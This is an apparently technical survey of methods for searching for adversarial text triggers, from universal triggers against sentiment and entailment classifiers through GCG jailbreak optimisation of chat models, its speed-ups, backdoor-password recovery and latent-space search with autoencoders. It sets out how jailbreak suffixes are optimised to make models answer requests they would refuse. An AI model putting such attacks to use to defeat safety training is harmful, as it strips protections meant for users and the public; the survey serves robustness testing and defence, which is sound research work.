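# Generating adversarial text triggers jointly or token by token

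## What a trigger is and what it means to generate one jointly

An adversarial trigger is a short piece of text that makes a language model give a wrong or unwanted output when added to an input. Researchers find triggers by automated search. Some searches change one word at a time, and others produce all the words together.

A well-known trigger is "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put these three words in front of film reviews that a classifier had to label as positive or negative. The classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search for triggers had excluded words that carry sentiment. A second trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. A single word reduced accuracy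 on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. The classifier was a small recurrent network of the 2010s, so these figures are dated, but later work on much larger models formulates the problem in almost the same way.

### The basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the entry for that token is 1 and the rest are 0. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of continuous numbers that the rest of the network processes. Software normally looks up the embedding in a table. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same result. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, which most of the searches in this field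 depend on.

The loss is a number that falls as the model's output approaches what the attacker wants. In the film-review attack, the loss is low when the classifier gives a high probability to "negative" for a positive review. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is how fast the loss changes as that number increases.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Work on triggers usually needs less, so in this report a white-box attack is one with access to the model's weights and gradients, and a black-box attack is one without it. A trigger transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made on. Transfer makes possible a black-box attack in which the attacker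 uses white-box search to make a trigger on a substitute model, then uses that trigger on the target.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The model gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity}(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has high perplexity, but very low perplexity doesn't guarantee good prose. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBench* that very low values of the quantity underlying perplexity often signal text that repeats the same word.

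### The universal objective

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is a universal trigger, meaning one trigger meant to work on any input from a dataset. The idea came from work on images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, trace it to a 2017 demonstration that a single faint pattern, added to most photographs, fools an image classifier. In text, a sequence of tokens takes the place of the pattern, and the search looks for

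$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,L(\tilde{y},\, f(t;x))\,\right].$$

Here $x$ is an input from the dataset $D$, $t;x$ is the trigger joined to that input, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants and $L$ is the loss. The attacker chooses the trigger with the lowest average loss over the inputs. In practice, a search averages over batches of examples because it cannot run the whole dataset at every step. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, use a looser version in which any wrong label counts as success. They also want the trigger to read as fluent text, which the formula does not require.

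No one can solve the formula by trying every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trigger of eight positions, there are $50{,}000^8$ candidates, or about $3.9 \times 10^{37}$. A computer that tested a billion a second would need roughly $10^{21}$ years to test them all.

Attacks on images can use gradient descent because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. Text is made of discrete tokens, so moving the embedding of "film" a little way down the gradient usually gives a point that doesn't correspond to any token. NIST lists this discreteness as one of the main challenges for attacks on language, along with the need to preserve the text's meaning.

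What the gradient can do is rank replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ as

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for $b$ in the one-hot vector at that position. One run of the model forwards and one backwards are enough to score every possible replacement at every position. But the estimate extends a straight line across the whole jump from one word to another, and the true loss may curve a good deal on the way.

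Cardoso and colleagues checked which of the replacements proposed by the gradient really helped when searching for texts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The helpful replacements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a better rank hardly raised the chance of an improvement. However, the largest improvements were concentrated near the top, so the gradient, though noisy, is still better than no guidance.

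### An example with two positions

Even perfect scores for single replacements would leave a difficulty. Take an invented trigger with two positions and two possible words, $a$ and $b$, with these losses:

| | second word *a* | second word *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **first word *a*** | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| **first word *b*** | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the search starts at $(a,a)$, with a loss of 1.0. Changing only the first token raises the loss to 1.2, and changing only the second raises it to 1.3. A search that accepts only single-token improvements therefore stops at $(a,a)$, while one that changes both tokens together reaches $(b,b)$, which has the lowest loss available, 0.2.

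Making each replacement alone raises the loss by 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, so adding the two changes predicts a loss of 1.5 for $(b,b)$. The actual loss is 1.3 lower because the two words interact, and scores for single replacements don't capture that interaction.

Changing one token at a time can still work. A search that must make the least bad replacement at each step, even if it raises the loss, would go from $(a,a)$ to $(b,a)$ and then to $(b,b)$. A beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, might also get there. But this is easy because the example is tiny. A realistic trigger of eight positions has about 400,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token, and the least bad of them isn't guaranteed to lead to a better trigger. Checking every two-token change would mean testing about 70 billion candidates, so a joint method needs a way to find good combinations without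 listing them.

One way is to let each position hold a mixture of words. Let $p$ be the probability of $b$ at the first position and $q$ the probability of $b$ at the second. If the two draws are independent, the expected loss is

$$1.0 + 0.2p + 0.3q - 1.3pq.$$

At $p = q = 0$, the starting point $(a,a)$, both slopes are positive, so gradient descent stays there even if it updates both positions at once. At $p = q = 0.5$ the slopes are −0.45 and −0.35, so both positions move towards $b$ together. The gain comes from starting at a mixture, where the gradient already reflects the interaction.

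Something similar happens with real models. Graham and colleagues trained small models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a planted password appeared in the text, then tried to recover the password with two searches that work mainly by replacing single tokens. When the password was one token long, the searches found it in 5.1% and 2.5% of cases. When it was two or three tokens long, neither search found it. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward signal until the complete password appears. This case is harder than the invented one because a half-finished password leaves the loss unchanged instead of raising it, so a joint method that follows gradients might find nothing to follow either. They also argue more generally that escaping a poor solution may take coordinated changes to several tokens.

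### Three meanings of "jointly"

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, describe separate token updates as a major drawback of Wallace and colleagues' search, because they say these updates lead to nonsensical phrases. They contrast this search with Song and colleagues' method, which generates triggers jointly. The word "jointly" has at least three uses in this literature that are easy to confuse.

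In simultaneous updating, every position changes in the same step. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses a table with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. With eight positions and 50,000 tokens, the table has 400,000 entries. Each row is converted into a probability distribution over tokens, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. Because the entries are continuous, one gradient step can adjust the whole table. At the end, the method draws a real token for each position separately from that position's distribution.

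Latent decoding searches over latent vectors rather than tokens. A latent vector is a list of continuous numbers that a text generator turns into a complete phrase. Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), by Song and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into such a vector and reconstructs the text from it. One change to the vector can change several words of the phrase, and the generator tends to produce words that go together because it was trained on ordinary English.

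The remaining use of "joint" refers to sampling from a learned joint distribution, which gives a probability to each complete text rather than separate probabilities to each position. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) approximates the joint distribution of prompts and responses with a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps. It draws varied and plausible samples from this distribution to make another model more robust. The same ability has harmless uses. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (Fujinuma and Sakaguchi, 2026) has such a model fill in the masked parts of a prompt template, guided by a few examples. The resulting prompts matched or beat templates designed by hand.

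A sampler is joint if it draws whole sequences with the probabilities the model gives them, even if it writes the words one at a time. Suppose a learned model gives probability one half to $(a,a)$ and one half to $(b,b)$. Each position is then equally likely to be $a$ or $b$, so a sampler that fills both positions at once and independently produces $(a,b)$ or $(b,a)$ half the time, although the model gives those pairs probability zero. A sampler that writes one word and conditions the next on it avoids this error. *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) therefore takes text written one token per step as the standard for the true joint distribution, and judges faster parallel writing by how closely it matches that standard. A method may thus be joint in one sense and not in another. Guo and colleagues update all positions together but draw the final tokens independently,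 while a diffusion model that writes a single token per step still draws from a joint distribution.

### Why researchers build triggers

Much of this work tests robustness. Few real attackers have the weights of the model they want to fool, but NIST says white-box attacks are studied mainly to test models against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. It also notes that the field has repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. A poor search can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

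Triggers also help diagnose what a model has learned. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the pairs that did follow as contradictions. In the training data, no word had a stronger statistical association with the contradiction label. Wallace and colleagues then took strongly associated words straight from the data, without a search, and "no" alone cut the model's accuracy on pairs that did follow to 2.26%. The model seems to have relied heavily on which words tend to accompany which label. For question-answering models, this explained only part of the effect. Graham and colleagues have a related aim for language models, which is to find the contexts that set off bad behaviour before a developer releases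 the model.

Finally, developers can train a model on the triggers that fool it. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with a news classifier that reads text character by character. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error rate on ordinary text from 8.27% to 7.65%. To save time during training, they applied all the best-scoring character changes at once after a single gradient computation, a crude form of simultaneous updating, and kept the slower, stronger beam search for the final test. They attributed most of the remaining failures to that difference in strength. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between generating triggers and retraining a sentiment classifier on them. In their results table, accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49% (the abstract reports 12% to 48%).

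Such training needs a steady supply of new attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that, for images, training on a fixed set of perturbations brought only marginal gains, while one scheme that generated new ones during training took 20 times the computation of normal training. A faster search would reduce the computation this defence needs.

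## The case for changing one token at a time

Greedy token-level search repeatedly replaces single tokens, each time choosing the replacement with the lowest loss among those it tries. Its main attraction is that every candidate is real text, so a researcher can add it to the inputs, run the model and measure the true loss. A search over mixtures of tokens measures the loss of an input that no one can type, and it has to convert each mixture into a single token at the end. The loss often rises during this conversion, and the increase is called the relaxation gap. Greedy search has no such gap because it needs no conversion.

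Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, suspect that the gap is wider in very large models. They think this is probably why relaxation methods had been largely unsuccessful against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

A trigger built from real tokens can still change when it is entered as text. If a search puts the tokens "film" and "s" side by side, the software that splits text into tokens may read them as the single token "films", so the model receives a different input from the one the search tested. Wallace and colleagues split the trigger into tokens again after each replacement, and found that the problem rarely mattered for short triggers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known greedy method for chat models, instead discards candidates that change when converted to text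 and back, unless all of them do (*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, 2025).

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Measuring the true loss of every single-token change to an eight-position trigger would take about 400,000 runs of the model, so greedy searches first use the HotFlip estimate to draw up a short list. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. A Taylor expansion gives the loss after the replacement as

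$$L(e') = L(e_i) + (e'-e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}L + \tfrac{1}{2}(e'-e_i)^{\top}H\,(e'-e_i) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Dropping everything after the linear term leaves

$$\Delta L \approx (e'-e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}L.$$

This is the earlier one-hot estimate in another form, because the derivative with respect to a token's one-hot entry is the dot product of that token's embedding and the gradient. Scoring each replacement therefore takes only one dot product. For all the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than running the model once.

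The estimate is a first-order approximation. The terms it drops grow with at least the square of the distance between the two embeddings, and that distance is often large. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at $e=0$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The estimate predicts a change of −2 for a token at $e=1$ and −6 for a token at $e=3$. The actual changes are −1 and +3, so the estimate ranks the replacement that raises the loss first. A search that shortlists both tokens and then measures their true losses still picks the token at $e=1$.

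All the methods below therefore use the gradient to propose replacements and the true loss to choose among them. Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking of replacements and found it noisy. They describe GCG as working on the assumption that the gradient predicts which replacements will lower the loss. The gradient needs to be only weakly predictive, since a few good replacements among the candidates are enough.

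Separate estimates also miss the interaction between tokens, but a one-at-a-time search captures it by recomputing the gradient after each change. In the earlier example with two positions, the slope for changing the second word to $b$ is +0.3 at $(a,a)$ but −1.0 at $(b,a)$, which equals the change in loss from $(b,a)$ to $(b,b)$.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built their beam search on this principle. They score a sequence of changes by adding the estimated effect of each one, computed after applying the previous changes. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ runs of the model. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Against their news classifier, the beam search succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search that kept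 just one candidate was less effective, especially at high confidence.

### Wallace and colleagues' search

Wallace and colleagues first choose the trigger's length and fill it with copies of a common word, so a three-word trigger starts as "the the the". They then repeat four steps:

1. Add the current trigger to a batch of examples and compute the gradient of the average loss at each trigger position.
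2. For each position, use the linear estimate to list the most promising replacements.
3. Go through the positions from left to right, try the listed replacements and measure their true loss on the batch.
4. Keep the best trigger, or the best few in a beam search, before moving to the next position.

The search for a trigger against the film-review classifier used 20 candidate replacements per position and kept one trigger at a time, so a pass over three positions took about 60 loss measurements. This small search was enough to find the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes".

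A single trigger word was enough to make the sentence-pair models fail. These models were trained on SNLI, which labels each pair of sentences as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, ESIM, with no trigger and with the most damaging of the five words the paper lists for each class.

| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with one word | Word |
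|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.49% | 0.03% | nobody |
| Neutral | 84.62% | 0.53% | nobody |
| Contradiction | 86.31% | 73.31% | joyously |

Triggers were much less effective on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A trigger meant for every pair can't increase the overlap in any particular pair, so it does little to change a prediction from contradiction to entailment.

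A single-word trigger is the easiest case for a greedy search because the word has no other trigger words to interact with. Reading comprehension is a harder test. The model answers a question by selecting a few words from a paragraph, and the trigger surrounds the attacker's chosen answer with other words. One trigger built around "new york" made the model give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Beam search made little or no difference for the classifiers but substantially improved the reading comprehension attacks, as would be expected if the words in longer triggers interact more.

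Shuffling a trigger's words gives results that support the same conclusion. A trigger for "when" questions succeeded 39.4% of the time in its original order. Across ten random orders of the words around the chosen answer, the success rate averaged 21.2%, but the best order reached 38.0%. Order therefore mattered, but more than one order worked. Wallace and colleagues also restarted their search from several random triggers and reached a similar loss each time. They conclude that many effective triggers exist.

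If good triggers are plentiful, a search that gets stuck short of one will often be close to another. This is probably the best reply to the worry that a token-by-token search will get stuck. It fails when there is only one solution and a partly correct guess scores no better than a wrong one, as with the planted two- and three-token passwords that Graham and colleagues' searches never found.

Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a gradient step and then returns to the permitted region. They moved each embedding a small distance down the gradient, then replaced it with the nearest real token's embedding. PGD converged more slowly than the linear estimate, so they used the estimate in all their experiments. PGD was likely slower because the nearest token after a small step is often the one already there. The result is evidence against this simple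 form of PGD, but weaker evidence against methods that keep a mixture of tokens at each position for many steps before choosing one.

### AutoPrompt and GCG

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of this search to find out what a language model already knows. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text. For film reviews, the input is the review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the word the model puts in the blank is taken as its classification of the review. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one trigger position, lists the $k$ replacements with the best estimates, and measures each with a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). It measures them on a different batch of examples from the one used for the list, so a replacement is less likely to win by chance. It returns the prompt that did best on held-out data at any point in the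 search.

RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with the resulting prompt, compared with 85.2% with one written by hand. The selected trigger was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Shin and colleagues admit that AutoPrompt is sometimes brittle, and attribute this to greedy search over such a large space of phrases.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG to make chat models comply with requests that they would normally refuse. For a request $x$, a trigger $t$ and a wanted response $y$ of $H$ tokens, the loss is

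$$L(t) = -\log p(y \mid x, t) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y_h \mid x, t, y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}).$$

GCG starts each step by computing one gradient, which it uses to list the $k$ most promising replacements at every position. It then draws $B$ candidates at random, each of which changes one token to a replacement from that position's list. It measures the true loss of all $B$ and keeps the candidate with the lowest. For a universal trigger, it sums the losses over several requests, starting with one and adding another whenever the trigger works on all those included so far.

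GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly by comparing replacements at all positions, while AutoPrompt picks one position before it measures anything. If that position has no good replacement, the step is wasted. Zou and colleagues found that GCG's small change had a surprisingly large effect for the same number of measurements.

GCG as published also differs from the plain greedy search in the two-position example. It replaces the current text with the best candidate in the batch, even if that candidate is worse than the current text, because it only compares candidates with each other. If the batch at $(a,a)$ contains both possible changes, GCG accepts the less bad one, and from there it can reach $(b,b)$.

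GCG isn't guaranteed to escape, because the published algorithm doesn't prevent a candidate from "replacing" a token with itself, and one such candidate would let the search stay at $(a,a)$. Traps that take several bad steps to leave are even harder to escape. After one bad step, the change that undoes it may have the lowest loss available, and GCG will go back if it draws that change. Since a later text can be worse than an earlier one, it also makes sense to save the best trigger found so far.

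Some methods closely related to GCG accept only improvements. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses a version of AutoPrompt that picks a position at random and ignores any replacement that doesn't lower the loss. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a search for passages that a document-retrieval system will match to many queries. When no candidate helps, the search leaves the text unchanged and tries the next-best group of replacements. Trying more groups makes better use of the gradient's noisy ranking, but neither search would ever leave $(a,a)$.

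### What a step costs

Each GCG step needs one forward pass and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) to make its lists, then $B$ more forward passes to measure the candidates. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with 100 candidates each would need 101,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, put the time for a single request at tens of minutes.

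Most attempts to speed this up still make the final choice by true loss and save time elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues use a much smaller "draft" model to screen the candidates. At each step, their method computes the loss of a small random sample of candidates on both the draft model and the large model, then measures how closely the two rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closer the agreement, the more candidates it discards based on the draft model's losses alone. It then computes the large model's loss for the rest. On Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, this reduced the average time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds.

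The success rate on single requests also rose, from 69% to 81%, which is surprising because the shortcut properly measures fewer candidates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness helps the search, much as noise can help when training a network. If they're right, strict greediness hurts the search, and some of GCG's success may come from its random sampling. Their test was crude, though, because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

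Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass by fitting a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations during a forward pass. They use the prediction only to make the lists of replacements. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chat models, success rates were similar with predicted and exact gradients, at 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B and 4.4% and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, the only model of the three tested that dates from 2025. Where the attacks worked at all, predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second as exact ones.

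The method removes only one backward pass per step and still measures every candidate, so the speed-up is larger than the number of passes removed would explain, and it may depend on the implementation. The formula also has to be fitted for each model, objective and type of request, so it saves time overall only when used for many attacks. But the success rates did not change, which is good evidence that greedy search can work with an approximate gradient, because measuring the true loss corrects the gradient's errors.

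Zhang and Wei try to improve the gradient by replacing it with a running average over recent steps, a standard technique called momentum. The average success rate of triggers meant to work on many requests rose from 38.1% to 48.6% within a fixed, short search on Vicuna 7B, another chat model from 2023. For single requests, it rose by only about one point. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because the results with momentum had a standard deviation of about 15 points over five runs.

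The search also keeps the trigger in a fixed position, usually at the end of the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the trigger at the beginning instead, on five open chat models released before 2025. Neither position was consistently better. On Qwen2.5 7B, triggers succeeded on 60% of requests when placed at the beginning and 45% when placed at the end, while on Mistral 7B the rates were 71% and 94%.

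Eddoubi and colleagues then tested finished triggers in both places and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either. For Vicuna, the success rate of triggers made for the beginning rose from 83% to 99%. Some increase is inevitable when an attack gets a second attempt, but testing a trigger in only one place understates how often it could succeed.

### Changing several tokens in one step

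A search that measures the loss on real text can change several tokens in one step. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), by Jia and colleagues, starts each step as GCG does, by measuring a batch of single-token changes. It then combines the best few one after another, so that the first combination contains one change, the next two, and so on. It measures the true loss of each combination and keeps the one with the lowest.

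In the two-position example, this method reaches the best trigger in a single step. It combines the two single changes, which give $(b,a)$ and $(a,b)$, into $(b,b)$, even though each is worse than the starting point on its own. With a realistic vocabulary, however, the method combines only the best single changes, so it misses a good pair unless both of its changes are among them.

The combinations also require extra measurements. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes this and proposes a more efficient version. It uses the gradient to select positions where a change looks worthwhile, picks some of them at random, and replaces the tokens at all of those positions within each candidate. This avoids the separate round of measurements, but the replacements haven't first been shown to help individually.

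The difference between greedy and joint search is thus a matter of degree. These variants are joint in the sense that they update several positions in the same step, and they still have no relaxation gap. However, they combine changes that look good separately, and cannot learn which ones work well together before measuring them. A gradient taken at a mixture of words already reflects some of the interaction between changes.

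### Why the triggers read as gibberish

GCG's loss contains the probability of the response given the trigger, but not the probability of the trigger itself. The difference is visible when one writes out the probability of both together:

$$-\log p(t, y \mid x) = -\log p(t \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, t).$$

The first term on the right is low when the trigger is a natural continuation of the request. GCG minimises only the second term, so a fluent trigger has the same loss as a string of fragments with the same effect. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also runs GCG without a fluency term. The losses for classifiers don't measure fluency either, since they depend only on the label the model predicts.

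Fluent triggers are also extremely rare among all possible ones. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 tokens would continue the text naturally at each of eight positions. Then only one in $1{,}000^8 = 10^{24}$ sequences is fluent. Unless fluent triggers are far more effective than the rest, a search that ignores fluency will almost certainly end on gibberish.

The words needn't be random, however. To elicit the position a sportsman plays, Shin and colleagues obtained the prompt "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which isn't grammatical but consists mostly of words about sport. The search favours words the model associates with the desired output, whether or not they form a sentence. Wallace and colleagues named grammatical triggers as a goal for future research.

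Adding the missing term to the loss is the obvious remedy, but it makes single-token changes harder. A search that changes "a dog barks" to "two dogs bark" one word at a time needs three changes, and every intermediate version is ungrammatical. Those versions have a higher fluency loss, so the search can get trapped at one good sentence before it reaches another, as in the two-position example.

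## The case for searching inside a text generator

Greedy search has difficulty producing grammatical text because it changes one word at a time, and a grammatical change often involves several words at once. A text generator avoids this problem by producing a complete phrase from a latent vector. A generator trained on ordinary writing turns most vectors into text that resembles it, so a researcher can search over vectors instead of words, optimizing only for low loss and relying on the generator for grammar.

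The example with two positions shows the possible gain. Suppose a generator has learned only the phrases $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, and a latent number $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability that it writes $(b,b)$. The expected loss is

$$1.0(1-s) + 0.2s = 1.0 - 0.8s.$$

This loss falls at every value of $s$, so gradient descent goes straight from $(a,a)$ to $(b,b)$. With an independent mixture at each position, gradient descent stayed at $(a,a)$ because the mixed pairs have higher losses. This generator never produces the mixed pairs, so if one of them had the lowest loss, no search of this generator could find it.

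The alternative is to add grammar to a greedy search. Arockiaraj and colleagues keep Wallace and colleagues' search but accept only replacements that fit a list of three-word patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalise phrases that have high perplexity under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. These phrases are grammatical but openly negative, so it is partly reasonable for a classifier to label a review containing one as negative. Longer triggers also require an unwieldy list of patterns, which a generator doesn't need.

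### Natural changes to a single input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched a generator's latent space before anyone used the idea for universal triggers. They wanted to change one particular sentence so that a classifier would give it a different label. Their method has a generator $G$, which turns a latent vector into a sentence, and an inverter $I$, which turns a sentence into a latent vector. For a sentence $x$ and a classifier $f$, they look for

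$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert z - I(x)\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search looks for the vector closest to the original sentence's vector that decodes to a sentence with a different label. Measuring distance between vectors rather than words is meant to keep the new sentence close in meaning to the original.

The search draws random vectors from a thin shell around $I(x)$, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If no label changes, it moves outwards to the next shell. Otherwise, it keeps the closest vector that changed the label. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times faster and gave similar results. Both versions need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on black-box systems and on models that have no gradients.

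In one example from SNLI, the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog". A simple classifier that averages word embeddings switched to entailment when the hypothesis became "The man is walking by the dog". The TreeLSTM, the most accurate of the three classifiers, needed a bigger change and switched to neutral for "A man is winning a race". A search that replaced one word at a time would have had to pass through versions such as "The man is winning his dog" to reach that sentence.

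Across 1,260 test sentences, the average distance to the nearest successful vector was 0.12 for the simple classifier, which had a test accuracy of 62%, and 0.26 for the TreeLSTM, which had 89%. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore suggest using this distance to compare how robust models are, even without labelled data. They also applied the search to the October 2017 version of Google Translate, looking for English sentences whose German translation dropped a verb. For example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

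In a small pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 86% of the sentences that fooled a mid-sized classifier to be grammatical, and 78% of those that fooled the TreeLSTM. They found only 58% of the TreeLSTM sentences similar to the original. The low similarity matters because the method assumes that a small step in latent space leaves the correct label unchanged. For the premise "The man walks among the large trees", the search found the hypothesis "The man is lost in a bed", which the TreeLSTM labelled a contradiction, arguably correctly.

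This method rewrites one input. A universal trigger has no single sentence to start from, so the generator has to write one standalone phrase that goes in front of every input.

### The autoencoder

Both this work and Song and colleagues' universal attack use a generator from Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a sentence $x$ into a latent vector $\text{enc}(x)$, and a decoder, which gives probabilities to sentences given a vector. Training lowers the reconstruction loss

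$$-\log p(x \mid \text{enc}(x)).$$

This trains the decoder only on vectors that come from real sentences, but a search needs to move through the space between them.

The adversarially regularised autoencoder adds a generator $g$, which turns random Gaussian noise $n$ into a latent vector, and a critic $c$, which gives each latent vector a score. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss.
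2. Adjust the critic so that it scores vectors from real sentences higher than vectors from the generator. In symbols, it maximises $\mathbb{E}_x[c(\text{enc}(x))] - \mathbb{E}_n[c(g(n))]$.
3. Adjust the encoder and the generator to shrink that same difference.

If the critic's slope cannot exceed 1, the largest difference it can achieve equals the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one set would have to move to match the other. Zhao, Kim and colleagues enforce this limit only crudely, by clipping the critic's weights. After training, the generator turns a random noise vector into a new vector, and the decoder turns that into text.

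A simpler design would drop the generator and force the encoder's vectors to follow a Gaussian distribution. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried this, the model collapsed and produced the same few samples repeatedly. The learned generator gives the encoder more freedom.

They tested the result with two measures. Forward perplexity is the perplexity of the generated sentences under a language model trained on real text, so it measures fluency. Reverse perplexity is the perplexity of real text under a language model trained on the generated sentences, so it also rises when the generator leaves out much of the language.

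| Source of text | Forward perplexity | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | – | 27.4 |
| Ordinary language model | 18.8 | 90.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 87.8 | 97.3 |
| Adversarially regularised autoencoder | 44.3 | 82.2 |

Lower is better in both columns. Adversarial training made the autoencoder's text about twice as fluent by this measure, but an ordinary language model of the same size still scored much better. The samples include "The dogs are sleeping in bed", which makes sense, and "A woman is trying on a microscope", which is grammatical but doesn't. A trigger from this generator will therefore tend to resemble English without necessarily making sense.

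The autoencoder's advantage is that its input is continuous. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues moved in a straight line between two latent vectors, "A man is on a ship path with the woman" became "A man is passing on a bridge with the girl". Several words changed together, and the sentence kept its structure. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model could make such gradual changes only through a combinatorial search.

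Passing a damaged sentence through the latent space also tends to make it more grammatical. Given the scrambled input "A woman sunglasses wearing", the model returned "A woman wearing sunglasses". After four word swaps per sentence, the original was easier to recover from the model's latent vector than from a plain autoencoder's (a reconstruction loss of 7.47, against 9.97), although the plain autoencoder copied undamaged text better. Zhao, Kim and colleagues admit that their model is sensitive to its training settings and that they tested it only on short sentences. The second limitation matters less here because triggers are usually only a few words long.

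### Natural Universal Trigger Search

Song and colleagues built NUTS, their search for universal triggers, on this autoencoder. Their copy of the autoencoder had learned from a dataset of a billion words. The search changes only the noise vector $n$. At each step the generator turns the noise into a latent vector $z$, the decoder turns $z$ into a trigger $t$, and the trigger goes in front of a batch of inputs that all have the same correct label $y$:

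$$z = \text{Generator}(n), \qquad t = \text{Decoder}(z), \qquad x' = t;x.$$

The loss $L$ is the average of $\log p(y \mid x')$, which falls as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The search needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the noise. Picking words from a vocabulary makes this difficult, because a small change in the decoder's scores usually leaves the word the same and sometimes switches it to another. NUTS uses a method similar to Gumbel-softmax, which passes an approximate gradient through the choice while the classifier still receives real words.

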